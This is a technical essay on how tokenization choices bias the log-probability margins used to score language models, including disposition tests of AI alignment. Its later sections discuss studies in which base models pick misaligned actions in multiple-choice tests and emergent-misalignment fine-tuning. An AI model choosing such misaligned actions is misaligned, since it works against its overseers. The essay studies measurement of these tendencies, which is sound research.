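The best recent evidence from larger models is about words in the prompt. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) studied first names. "Emily", for example, can be one token, while "Emilee" can be two. Of nearly 500,000 names, 23,095 were single tokens in at least one of 12 tokenizers, but only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12.

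The effect of a name's tokenization is hard to separate from the effects of its other properties. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that BERT's tokenizer keeps White and male names as single tokens more often than other names. Models treated names from different groups differently even when the names had the same number of tokens, and their treatment of names within a group also varied with the number of tokens.

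Nayeem and Rafiei therefore matched 200 pairs of names on frequency, length, and associated race and gender, among other things. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three tokens. They put the names into prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessments and loans, and read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "worried" from a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. On average, single-token names shifted 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points of probability towards the favourable adjectives or, in the medical prompts, towards adjectives expressing more worry.

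The effect was much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, and it was reversed for loans in Ministral. More importantly for anyone who scores candidates, by the time the effect reached the model's output, it had weakened for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical assessments. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the tokens cause these differences, because they couldn't see how often or in what contexts each name appeared in the models' training data.

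## Summing over all tokenizations of a candidate

An ordinary score covers only a candidate's canonical tokenization. The text's marginal probability also includes every other token sequence that spells it:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(token sequence | prompt), over all token sequences that spell the text

The sum includes only sequences that end exactly where the candidate ends, unlike the coverings used to repair a prompt. For most English text the sum is almost the same as the canonical probability, but for some rare words it is thousands of times larger.

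### Four ways to spell "cab"

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with six tokens: "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". These tokens can spell "cab" in four ways. The probabilities below are invented.

| Tokens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "cab" | 6.0% | 6.000% |
| "ca", "b" | 2.0% × 10% | 0.200% |
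| "c", "ab" | 3.0% × 5% | 0.150% |
| "c", "a", "b" | 3.0% × 10% × 5% | 0.015% |
| **Marginal probability** | | **6.365%** |

The canonical tokenization, "cab", has 94% of the total. Its score is −2.81 and the log of the sum is −2.75, so ordinary scoring puts the word 0.06 nats too low. This shortfall depends only on the canonical tokenization's share of the total:

shortfall = −log(canonical share)

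A share of 99% gives a shortfall of 0.01 nats, 90% gives 0.11, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. The corrected margin is the original margin plus the preferred candidate's shortfall minus the dispreferred candidate's. If the two shortfalls are equal, the margin doesn't change.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach

A short word has few enough tokenizations to list. "Tokens" has 52 under Llama 2's vocabulary, according to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The abstract of that paper has more than 10²⁶⁷.

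Counting the tokenizations is easy even for a long text. A program can represent the text as a graph of positions, with an arrow from one position to a later one wherever a token matches the text between them, and count the paths from start to end. Summing the probabilities of the tokenizations is much harder, because the model's probability for each token depends on all the tokens before it. Two paths that reach the same position can have different probabilities for everything that follows, so the program can't merge them.

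Geh and colleagues prove that the most likely tokenization of a text is hard to find. Deciding whether any tokenization has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other hard problems. They also prove that computing the marginal probability is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems.

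Both proofs turn a logic puzzle into a text. The puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with at most three variables per condition. For example, if the conditions are "x or y is true" and "x or y is false", the text is "abcabcdd" and the vocabulary is "a", "ab", "bc", "c" and "d".

The text has one "abc" for each variable. The tokens can split it as "a", "bc", which stands for true, or as "ab", "c", which stands for false. The text also has one "d" for each condition. Geh and colleagues construct a model that gives a "d" a probability near 1 if the earlier splits meet its condition, and near 0 if they don't:

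| First "abc" (x) | Second "abc" (y) | Conditions met | Probability of "dd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a", "bc" (true) | "a", "bc" (true) | First only | Near 0 |
| "a", "bc" (true) | "ab", "c" (false) | Both | Near 1 |
| "ab", "c" (false) | "a", "bc" (true) | Both | Near 1 |
| "ab", "c" (false) | "ab", "c" (false) | Second only | Near 0 |

The model gives all four ways of splitting the "abc" parts the same probability. A likely tokenization therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The sum over all tokenizations is close to that shared probability times the number of solutions (2 here). Anyone who could compute the sum quickly could therefore also count the solutions quickly.

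The proofs assume that a language model can have any next-token probabilities, including ones designed to encode a puzzle. They rule out a fast method that computes the sum exactly for every model and text, unless well-known problems believed to be hard turn out to be easy. They don't show that the total probability of an ordinary sentence is hard to approximate under an ordinary model.

### Estimating the sum from samples

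Researchers usually estimate the sum with importance sampling, which works like this:

1. Choose a proposal, a procedure that draws random tokenizations of the text and gives the probability of drawing each one.
2. Draw a tokenization.
3. Compute the model's probability for it.
4. Divide by the probability of drawing it.
5. Repeat, and average the results.

The division in step 4 corrects for the fact that the proposal draws some tokenizations too often and others too rarely.

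Geh and colleagues use a look-ahead proposal, which samples one token at a time from the model's predictions after excluding every token that doesn't match the text and rescaling the rest to 100%. For "cab", the possible first tokens are "cab" (6%), "ca" (2%) and "c" (3%), which become 54.5%, 18.2% and 27.3%. After "ca", only "b" matches, so its probability rises from 10% under the model to 100% under the proposal.

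| Tokens | Model's probability | Chance of drawing it | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cab" | 6.000% | 54.5% | 11.0% |
| "ca", "b" | 0.200% | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| "c", "ab" | 0.150% | 9.1% | 1.65% |
| "c", "a", "b" | 0.015% | 18.2% | 0.08% |

With enough draws, the average approaches the correct 6.365%. But no single draw comes close, and a score based on one draw is 0.93 nats too low on average. This bias arises because taking the logarithm lowers the score more for an underestimate than it raises it for an equally large overestimate. The bias shrinks with more draws, but two candidates may need very different numbers of draws, so the remaining error can change the margin between their scores.

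The ideal proposal would draw each tokenization in proportion to the model's probability for it. Every division would then give exactly 6.365%, so one draw would be enough. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the sum.

A simpler improvement is to score the canonical tokenization separately and estimate only the rest. In the example, 6.0% is then known exactly and only 0.365% needs estimating. Even if the estimate for the rest is double the true value, the final score is off by less than 0.06 nats.

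### Three proposals

*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) uses a UnigramLM tokenizer as the proposal distribution. The tokenizer has a probability for every token, so it can draw random tokenizations without running the language model. But these probabilities ignore context, so the tokenizer often draws sequences with very low probability under the language model.

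They drew 128 tokenizations for each document and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word (lower is better). On German web text, perplexity was 194.0 with the canonical tokenization alone and 206.9 with plain sampling. The marginal probability can't be lower than the probability of the canonical tokenization, so the increase is entirely estimation error. Perplexity fell to 192.8 when they always included the canonical tokenization and never drew the same one twice. It was 192.2 when they summed the probabilities of the 128 tokenizations that the tokenizer ranked highest.

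Those figures also depend on splitting a repeated word the same way throughout a document. When Cao and Rimell let the split vary, plain sampling did even worse, at 219.6. Their model was much worse at predicting a repeated word when its tokens differed from those used earlier. In English news that the model hadn't trained on, words had an average loss of 4.2 on first use, 2.6 when repeated in the same tokens and 16.7 when repeated in different tokens. A candidate that reuses words from the prompt should therefore have little probability outside its canonical tokenization.

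Chirkova and colleagues use the language model itself to sample a tokenization of the text, roughly one word at a time. For each word, the program lists up to 128 tokenizations, starting with those that have the fewest tokens. The model scores each one given the tokens already chosen, and the program draws one with probability proportional to its score. This works with any tokenizer, including byte-pair encoding.

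For "cab", this method would list and score all four tokenizations, so their sum would be exact. The sum is also exact for any other one-word candidate if the program can list all of its tokenizations. With longer candidates, the proposal can still be inaccurate because it chooses a word's tokens without accounting for their effect on later words. The method is also slow, since a ten-word candidate can need up to 1,280 scorings per draw.

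The look-ahead proposal works with any tokenizer too, but it considers only the next token, not the rest of the word. In the example, it therefore draws the canonical tokenization just 54.5% of the time, although that tokenization has 94% of the probability. (Geh and colleagues credit this proposal to Chirkova and colleagues, whose paper describes the word-by-word method instead.)

### A cheaper lower bound

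In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found that much of the non-canonical probability belongs to sequences that are almost canonical, such as those that split a single token in two. Their method lists all of these, adds random sequences up to a maximum length, and sums the model's probabilities for the whole list. The list leaves out some sequences but has no duplicates, so the total can't exceed the true sum.

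They used this lower bound to check the look-ahead method on the non-canonical part of the sum, giving each method 1,000 sequences. The look-ahead estimate fell below the lower bound, and was therefore too low, in 52–83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. One reason may be that it keeps drawing the same few sequences. On question answering, the new method was also 1.4 to 36.5 times faster, because scoring a finished sequence takes one run of the model, while generating one takes a run for every token.

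A researcher who compares short candidates can use the first step alone as a check. In " complied.", the full stop can't be split, and " complied" has nine characters, so there are at most eight ways to split it in two. If those sequences add almost nothing to the canonical probability, the remaining tokenizations probably add little too.

### How much the canonical score leaves out

Chirkova and colleagues estimated the difference between canonical and marginal scores, in bits per character, for two older models, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and BLOOM with 1.7 billion. Multiplying one of their figures by 60 and by 0.693 gives the difference in nats for a 60-character candidate.

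| Text | Model | Difference, bits per character | Relative difference | Nats per 60 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.0050 | 0.45% | 0.21 |
| News | GPT-2 | 0.0028 | 0.30% | 0.12 |
| Transcribed speech | GPT-2 | 0.0204 | 1.99% | 0.85 |
| Twitter | GPT-2 | 0.0307 | 1.56% | 1.28 |
| Transcribed speech | BLOOM | 0.0020 | 0.23% | 0.08 |
| Twitter | BLOOM | 0.0236 | 1.32% | 0.98 |
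| French | BLOOM | 0.0008 | 0.10% | 0.03 |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 0.0088 | 1.00% | 0.37 |
| Basque | BLOOM | 0.0163 | 1.31% | 0.68 |

Most of the differences they measured are below 0.5%. These percentages can mislead, though, because the margin between two candidates depends on absolute differences. For GPT-2, transcribed speech has the largest relative difference, but tweets lose more nats. An average loss of 1.28 nats would be large compared with the invented example's margin of 2.0 if it affected only one of the two candidates. If both candidates were in the same style, both would lose something, and part of the loss would cancel.

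Cao and Rimell found effects of a similar size. Their largest improvement was on abstracts of scientific papers, where perplexity fell by 1.9%, which amounts to about 0.19 nats for a ten-word candidate. On news, the kind of text their model was trained on, the improvement was about 0.03 nats for a candidate of the same length.

### A few words cause most of the difference

The loss varies widely between words, which the averages don't show. In Chirkova and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, the proposal gave the canonical tokenization a probability above 99.9% for 90% of the words, including "larger" and "resemble". Ten such words would lose a total of at most 0.01 nats. For 0.7% of the words, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", the canonical tokenization had a probability below 50%.

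They also listed every tokenization of several short texts to check their estimates. These exact sums are the most direct evidence for short candidates:

| Text | Shortfall of the canonical score (nats) |
|---|---|
| "It's Friday today" | 0.0001 |
| "snowboarding is cool" | 0.001 |
| "Television morning show" | 0.004 |
| "Did organgatuangs fly" | 0.35 |
| "runspiration from quotes" | 0.60 |

The two texts with a large shortfall each contain a misspelled or invented word. A model learns to use the canonical tokens of a common word because they appear together many times in its training data. The canonical tokens of an unusual word rarely or never appear together there, so the model may assign just as much probability to another way of splitting the word.

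Geh and colleagues also found this in correctly spelled English. Gemma assigns 47.4% of the total probability of " tongueless" to the canonical tokenization and 51.8% to the more sensible split " tongue", "less". Scoring only the canonical tokenization therefore underestimates the string's log-probability by 0.75 nats.

Their most extreme example is the rare word "Hypnopaturist". The tokenizer splits it into "Hyp", "nop", "atu" and "rist", but this split accounts for only 0.0004 of the word's total probability, while "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" accounts for 0.9948. Ordinary scoring therefore underestimates the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500, or 7.8 nats. If only one candidate contained a word like this, the error could easily decide the comparison.

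Strange formatting can have a similar effect. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* gives the example of a short encyclopedia entry about an actor, from a dataset that puts spaces around punctuation and writes a hyphen as "@-@". Under GPT-2, the canonical tokenization has only 2.7% of the entry's total probability and ranks fourth among the sequences the paper lists, so scoring it alone underestimates the entry's log-probability by about 3.6 nats.

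### Newer models

Newer models still generate text in non-canonical tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* because many companies charge per token. They gave models each prompt 100 times and looked for replies with identical text but different token counts. Models from both OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families produced such replies. In one German translation by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same sentence took 26 tokens in one reply and 28 in another because the model split "südöstlichen" (southeastern) and "Brasilien" (Brazil) differently.

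Across four tasks in German, 6–22% of replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5–29% of replies from the Qwen model were non-canonical. If a model wrote a particular text non-canonically 18% of the time, the canonical score for that text would be 0.2 nats too low. At 29%, it would be 0.34 nats too low. These conversions are rough because the reported rates are averages over many different replies.

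Non-canonical splits also tend to repeat. In longer German translations by one of OpenAI's models, once a word had appeared in non-canonical tokens, all its later occurrences used the same tokens in 88% of cases. If a rare word appears five times in a candidate, the total shortfall may therefore be closer to that from one occurrence than to five times that amount.

Geh and colleagues likewise found that longer texts generated from scratch are less likely to be fully canonical. The results for Llama 3.2 1B in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* imply that only about a third of the complete texts the model generates are fully canonical. A single unusual split makes a whole text non-canonical, so this share can be low even though the shortfalls for ordinary sentences are tiny. Also, most of the non-canonical texts that Geh and colleagues examined were code or in languages other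 than English.

Vieira and colleagues report the largest difference. Their improvement from beam summing with Llama 3.2 1B would amount to 5 nats over 60 characters of English. This is hard to believe for ordinary text, since Hayase and colleagues found no such difference in their comparison. Geh and colleagues, who tested answers from a science quiz, also never found an estimated marginal probability meaningfully above the canonical one. For English candidates made of common words, the best estimate of the difference is a small fraction of a nat.

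### Accuracy gains from non-canonical sequences

Geh and colleagues got higher accuracy on multiple-choice tests by adding non-canonical tokenizations. They scored answer texts with the look-ahead method and chose the number of draws that worked best on a separate set of questions. The gain is unexpected if the marginal and canonical probabilities are nearly equal, because both should then almost always lead to the same answer.

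| Test | Model | Canonical | Sampled estimate | Change (points) | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 60.4% | +0.81 | 41 |
| | Gemma 2B | 54.7% | 55.8% | +1.10 | 256 |
| | Mamba 130M | 32.4% | 31.6% | −0.80 | 256 |
| SocialIQA | Llama 2 7B | 44.1% | 45.4% | +1.33 | 238 |
| | Gemma 2B | 48.7% | 48.9% | +0.21 | 140 |
| | Mamba 130M | 39.1% | 40.9% | +1.80 | 256 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 7B | 30.8% | 33.1% | +2.33 | 7 |
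| | Gemma 2B | 30.2% | 31.0% | +0.76 | 163 |
| | Mamba 130M | 16.6% | 22.3% | +5.69 | 1 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, but this is poor evidence for scoring by marginal probability. More draws bring the estimate closer to the marginal probability, so if the marginal probability were responsible for the gains, they should be most reliable with many draws. Instead, the two largest gains came from one draw and seven draws, when the estimates were still very noisy. Geh and colleagues also say that the gains appear before the estimates converge.

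The largest gain has a simpler explanation. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would get about 25% right, and Mamba did worse than that under both methods. Random noise moves the accuracy of a model that scores below chance up towards 25%. That can't explain the gain for Llama 2, which started above 25%, but its gain of 2.33 points is only about 23 of the test's 1,000 questions.

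Geh and colleagues also tested a weighted mixture of two scores, one from the canonical tokenization and one from all the others. For Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, the best mixture on the separate questions gave the canonical score a weight of 2%, and accuracy rose from 30.8% to 34.0%. The canonical tokenization normally has nearly all the weight in the marginal probability. The experiment suggests that non-canonical sequences contain useful information about the right answer, but such a mixture no longer measures the probability the model assigns to each text.

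In a newer test, Pohl and colleagues found much less benefit. They used Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on 250 questions from each of three datasets and compared the canonical score with estimates of the sum over non-canonical tokenizations alone. Canonical scoring was nearly always the most accurate. With Gemma 3 27B on the ARC science questions, its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 81.1% for their own method and 52.8% for the look-ahead method. The main exception was a medical exam, where excluding the canonical tokenization raised the larger Llama 2 model's accuracy from 36.6% to as much as 40.7%.

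This doesn't test the full marginal probability either, because Pohl and colleagues left out its largest term. Zheng and colleagues showed that models can usually read unusual tokens, so the low scores don't mean that they can't.

### Excluding non-canonical sequences

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* proposes the opposite correction. Non-canonical sequences never occur in training data, so the paper treats any probability they receive as a mistake and sets it to zero, either globally or locally.

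The global version keeps only the complete outputs that are canonical from beginning to end. It divides each one's probability by Z, the total probability of all canonical outputs, so that they add up to 100%. Since Z is the same for every text, it cancels out when a researcher compares two complete canonical texts, A and B:

(P(A) ÷ Z) ÷ (P(B) ÷ Z) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

If Z is 40%, for example, both probabilities become 2.5 times as large and the margin stays the same. Ordinary canonical scoring therefore gives the same margin as the global version, so there is no need to compute Z.

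This holds exactly only if each text includes the end of the output. If the candidates stop earlier, the global version also depends on how likely the rest of the output is to stay canonical. If that probability is 90% after one candidate and 80% after the other, the margin shifts by log(0.90 ÷ 0.80), or 0.12 nats, in favour of the first.

At each position, the local version sets the probability of every token that would make the sequence non-canonical to zero and rescales the others to sum to 100%. After " comp", for example, it rules out "lied", because the tokenizer would have used " complied". If a bad cut had split a candidate this way, the candidate would get a probability of zero, which would at least alert the researcher to the mistake.

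Rescaling at every position can change the margin between two canonical texts, an effect the paper calls warping. In the running example, suppose the local version removes 2% of the probability after " complied" and 5% at each of the three positions after " refused". The change at the first position is the same for both candidates, so it does not affect the margin.

| Candidate | Ordinary score | Increase from rescaling | Local score |
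|---|---|---|---|
| " complied." | −5.5 | 0.02 | −5.48 |
| " refused to stop." | −7.5 | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 | −7.35 |
| **Margin** | **2.0** | | **1.87** |

The refusal gains more because the model wastes more probability after it, and because the refusal has more positions to rescale. The local version can therefore slightly favour candidates with more tokens.

The paper proves that both versions bring a model's predictions at least as close to the true distribution of token sequences as the original model's. It also measured the loss on two collections of English text, in bits per text (lower is better):

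| Collection | Model | Ordinary | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Llama 3.2 1B | 171.2 | 171.1 | 169.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| WikiText | Llama 3.2 1B | 286.7 | 284.4 | 285.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

For a given model, the global version improves every text by the same amount, which is 1.4 bits for the 8-billion-parameter model. The local version's improvement varies between texts. For the same model, it is close to zero on the Penn Treebank and 2.4 bits on WikiText, whose texts average about 295 characters. At WikiText's rate per character, a 60-character candidate would gain about 0.34 nats, and the margin between two candidates would change only by the difference in their gains.

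According to the paper, the global version is better in principle because it preserves the ratios between canonical texts, but the local version is far easier to use for generation. A program can generate text with the global version by discarding every non-canonical output and starting again, which takes 1 ÷ Z attempts on average, while the local version needs only one attempt.

Chatzi and colleagues independently proposed the local version to stop companies from charging different prices for the same text. In their German tests, it did about as well as ordinary generation, with translation quality scores of 0.70 compared with 0.72 for Llama, and 0.71 compared with 0.73 for Qwen. They also point out that the proofs guarantee getting closer only to the true distribution of token sequences, not to the true distribution of texts, because an ordinary model's probability for a text includes its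 non-canonical spellings.

A canonical-only model discards more than 99.9% of the probability of "Hypnopaturist", although the original model would readily write the word with other tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* warns that the restriction may most affect rare words and unconventional spellings. The marginal probability is the right quantity for a researcher who wants to know what a model would write when it runs normally. If a company generates text with the local version, the local scores describe that model's behaviour better.

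## How much a comparison of dispositions can change

Tokenization changes the margin between two candidates only if it affects their scores unequally. To see by how much, we can split each measured score into two parts:

measured score = text-level score + error

The text-level score is the log of the probability that the model gives to the intended text after the prompt, counting every token sequence and forcing no token boundary where the prompt ends. The error is whatever the scoring method adds or leaves out. Subtracting one candidate's score from the other's gives:

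measured margin = text-level margin + (error of preferred candidate − error of dispreferred candidate)

Suppose the text-level margin between " complied." and " refused to stop." is 2.0 nats. These are some invented errors and their effects:

| Error for " complied." | Error for " refused to stop." | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|
| −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| −3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

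Most errors are negative, because the method misses some of the candidate's probability. An error can also be positive, as when the score for " mat" includes the probability of "matron".

A word with its own token gains an advantage during training, so the text-level score already includes that advantage, and the model does write such words more often. The advantage belongs in the score if a researcher wants to predict what the model will write. But if the question is whether the model leans towards compliance, including it misleadingly credits the model with a preference that comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the estimates below count it as an error.

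### Shared errors cancel

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, report an example of how much can cancel. They had Qwen3 models answer reading-comprehension questions in a chat format and scored the letters A to D twice, with and without a space in front. A reply in this format starts on a new line, so the letter normally has no space. (The extra space changes the text as well as the token, so this isn't purely a difference in tokenization.)

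On one set of 240 questions, the four letters without a space had a median total probability of almost exactly 1. With a space, the median was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when the prompt gave away the answer and 10⁻¹¹ when it didn't. This drop of 25 to 31 nats is far larger than any margin in this field, but it affected all four letters, and the model's choice stayed the same on 96% of the questions. Accuracy was 69.6% with the space and 72.1% without it.

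The cancellation wasn't perfect. In a second test with three Qwen3 models, scoring the letters with a space instead of without one changed between 4 and 9 of 240 choices. Whenever a model named a letter in its written answer, that letter matched the choice scored without the space, so the changed choices were errors caused by the space.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Many studies ask how further training changes a model, and compare the same margin at two checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Any error that stays the same drops out:

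change in measured margin = change in text-level margin + change in the difference between the errors

Suppose the errors differ by −1 nat at both checkpoints, and the text-level margin rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The measured margin then rises from −0.6 to −0.1. The researcher would measure the change correctly but wrongly conclude that both checkpoints favour refusal.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* subtracts the original model's margin from the fine-tuned model's margin for each item. *Assert, don't describe* compares a model fine-tuned on 100 passages with some feature, such as emotional words, to one fine-tuned on 100 passages without it. In each study, the two models share the same tokenizer, prompts and answers, so fixed errors cancel.

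Fixed errors in the margins don't cancel in a win rate, the share of items on which the preferred candidate scores higher. Suppose the margins on different items follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and training raises their average from 0 to 0.5. The win rate rises from 50% to 69%. If every margin also contains a fixed error of −2 nats, the win rate rises only from 2% to 7%, even though training changed the margins by the same amount.

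### What doesn't cancel

Some errors change as the model trains. In theory, the advantage a word gets from being a single token starts at about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. Lesci and colleagues measured 2.88 nats at the end of training in their smallest model. If one candidate's key word is a single token and the other's is split, this change alone could move the margin by about 7.5 nats between the first checkpoint and the last. Most of the drop comes early, so later checkpoints are safer to compare. But the effect grew slowly for the rest of training in that model, so it may not cancel completely between later checkpoints.

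Errors can also vary with model size. Xu and colleagues found that a prompt ending inside a token degrades the predictions of larger models at least as much as those of smaller ones. If such a prompt affects only one candidate, the margin between candidates could change steadily with model size and look like a trend in the disposition.

Comparing models with different tokenizers is harder, because the same candidate can have a different number of tokens in each. *Assert, don't describe* reports an average margin of 0.774 nats per token for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.594 for Mistral 7B, both in favour of answers that support animal welfare. If Mistral's tokenizer split the answers into 30% more tokens than Llama's, the two models could have identical total margins. Fine-tuning on passages with hedged language lowered the margin by 0.142 in Llama and 0.095 in Mistral, and token counts could explain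 part of that difference. The effect of confident claims was 0.192 in Llama and 0.013 in Mistral, which is too large a gap for token counts to explain.

Changing the tokenizer can also make a test stop working. Guo and colleagues checked the answers " 1" to " 5" on 11 models. On seven, all five answers start with the same token, so a score based on the first token can't distinguish them. The test works on the other four models, where the first tokens differ.

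### Which margins could reverse

The table below lists the error sizes from the earlier sections. The third column assumes that the whole error works against " complied." in the running example, which has a margin of 2.0. The last three columns show whether the error could reverse margins of 0.2, 1 and 5 nats.

| Distortion | Size for one candidate (nats) | Margin of 2.0 becomes | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
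| Prompt ends inside a token | 2.3 to 7.5 on average | −0.3 to −5.5 | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Space left at the end of the prompt | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Candidate stops inside a token | 11 in one example | −9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing marks the end of the last word | 0.05 to 2.3, if the word ends there 95% to 10% of the time | 1.95 to −0.3 | Often | Sometimes | Almost never |
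| Key word has no token of its own | 1 to 2.9 on average | 1.0 to −0.9 | Yes | Borderline or yes | Not on average |
| Only canonical tokens counted, common words | Below 0.01 | 1.99 | No | No | No |
| Only canonical tokens counted, rare or misspelled word | 0.35 to 7.8 in examples | 1.65 to −5.8 | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |

These answers are inferences because the error sizes come from copying tasks, encyclopedia text, small models trained for one experiment and a few single words. Nobody has measured them on candidates from a disposition test. An error is as likely to widen the margin between two candidates as to narrow it, unless the researcher knows which candidate it affects.

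For the row on word endings, an open ending can reverse a margin of 0.2 nats if the word has less than an 82% chance of ending where the candidate does. That chance must be below 37% to reverse a margin of 1 nat, and below 0.7% to reverse a margin of 5 nats.

In an English test with ordinary words, whole sentences and prompts that end after a complete word, most of these rows don't apply. The main one left is the advantage a word gets from having its own token. A margin of 5 nats in such a test is very unlikely to come from tokenization. I would trust a margin of 1 nat only if the tokenizer treats the key words alike, and a margin of 0.2 nats only if it also holds across many different wordings.

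Errors can add up. If splitting the key word of " complied." lowered that completion's score by 1 nat, and an open ending raised the refusal's score by 0.7 nats, the margin would fall from 2.0 to 0.3 nats.

### Percentage points are not nats

The row for the stranded space lists no size in nats because *Mind the Gap* measured the effect in accuracy, which can't be converted to nats without knowing how the margins are distributed.

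Suppose an error adds 0.3 nats to every margin in a test where the average margin is zero. The win rate rises from 50% to 62% if the margins have a standard deviation of 1 nat, but only to 52% if they have a standard deviation of 5 nats. The gain of more than 11 points that Qwen 2.5 72B made on one dataset could therefore come from a shift of a fraction of a nat, if the model's margins were close to zero on many questions. In Guo and colleagues' test, a penalty of at least 25 nats changed accuracy by only 2.5 points because it applied to all the letters.

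A small change in accuracy doesn't prove that the margins are accurate. If one answer leads by 10 nats on every item, a 5-nat error against that answer halves every margin without changing any choice.

### Errors that repeat across items

Random errors matter less in a test with many items. If a rare word lowers the preferred candidate's score on one item and the dispreferred candidate's score on another, the errors partly cancel in the average. With N independent items, the random error in the average margin is about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the margins.

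An error that always works in the same direction doesn't shrink. Suppose every dispreferred answer contains the word "conceal", the tokenizer splits it, and this adds 0.2 nats to the average margin. The model actually has no preference, and the margins have a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the average comes out at exactly 0.2, the researcher gets these intervals:

| Items | 95% interval for the average margin |
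|---|---|
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| 4,174 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

With 50 items, the researcher would correctly report no clear preference, but with 4,174 the result would look highly significant even though it came entirely from the tokenizer. Tests written from a template, or by another language model that overuses certain phrases, are especially likely to repeat a word in this way.

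Repeating a test doesn't reveal an error that every run shares. *Assert, don't describe* trains each model with five random seeds and tests them all on the same 50 items, so its significance tests account for the randomness of training but not for an error in the items. Tice and colleagues report standard errors over eight versions of each prompt, but all eight end in the same characters, so the standard errors can't reflect an error caused by that ending.

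### How disposition tests score letters

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly. To test the base models, they describe a situation, list two actions as "(A)" and "(B)", and end the prompt with "Answer: (". They use four layouts of the prompt and both orders of the actions. On questions related to the added documents, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

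| Added documents | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| AI behaving badly | 50.8% |
| AI behaving well | 9.2% |

Ending the prompt with an opening bracket is a good choice, because the space comes before the bracket and the letter never needs one. Guo and colleagues found that " (A)" and " (B)" start with the same token on all 11 models they checked. That token must end before the letter, so a prompt that stops after the bracket is unlikely to split a token in these models' vocabularies.

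The same finding matters to anyone who scores " (A)" as a whole answer, the format used in the model-written evaluations that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Scores based on the first token would always tie, because every option starts with the same token.

Tokenization is very unlikely to explain the drop from 44.7% to 9.2%, because the models read the same prompts and each answer is one token. The rise from 44.7% to 50.8% is less certain. *Mind the Gap* found that the position of a space changed accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 to 2.5 points depending on the model, and by more than 11 points for one model on another dataset, so a scoring choice can affect two models differently. But those models differed from each other far more than Tice and colleagues' models do. A better reason for caution is that the rise disappears on the questions without matching documents, where the rates are 39.6%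 and 40.1%.

In two other comparisons from the same study, the format changes along with the model. Tice and colleagues added their multiple-choice practice questions during the last stage of base training. In the first 2,000 steps of this stage, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI became much less misaligned, although its training data still included such documents. The researchers have no clear explanation, but one possibility is that the model was still learning to connect letters with answers, so its earlier choices were weaker evidence of its disposition.

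After the models are trained as assistants, the format changes again and the prompts no longer end in "Answer: (". The rate for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI rose from 9.2% to between 9.3% and 14.1%, depending on the system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to safety training that covered other kinds of risk, but the new format could also have contributed.

Measured differences in disposition between models are often small. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested a model trained on text about a desired character throughout pretraining. Before assistant training, it scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, and an ordinary model scored 49.3%. The 2.8-point difference wasn't statistically significant, and moving a space can change accuracy by about that much.

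### How disposition tests score full answers

Studies that score full texts usually take the mean per token:

| Study | Candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Assert, don't describe* | Two answers that share most of their vocabulary, differing by 1.26 tokens on average | Mean per token |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | An aligned and a misaligned reply | Mean per token, minus the same margin in the original model |
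| *AgentHabit* (2026) | Full definitions of different habits | Mean per token, with the sum as a check |

Both base models in *Assert, don't describe* preferred the answer that supports animal welfare on 48 of the 50 items. Llama's margin was 0.774 nats per token, or about 15 nats per answer if the answers average 20 tokens. A split word that lowers an answer's log-probability by 1 nat would change its per-token mean by only 0.05, so tokenization can't plausibly reverse the overall preference.

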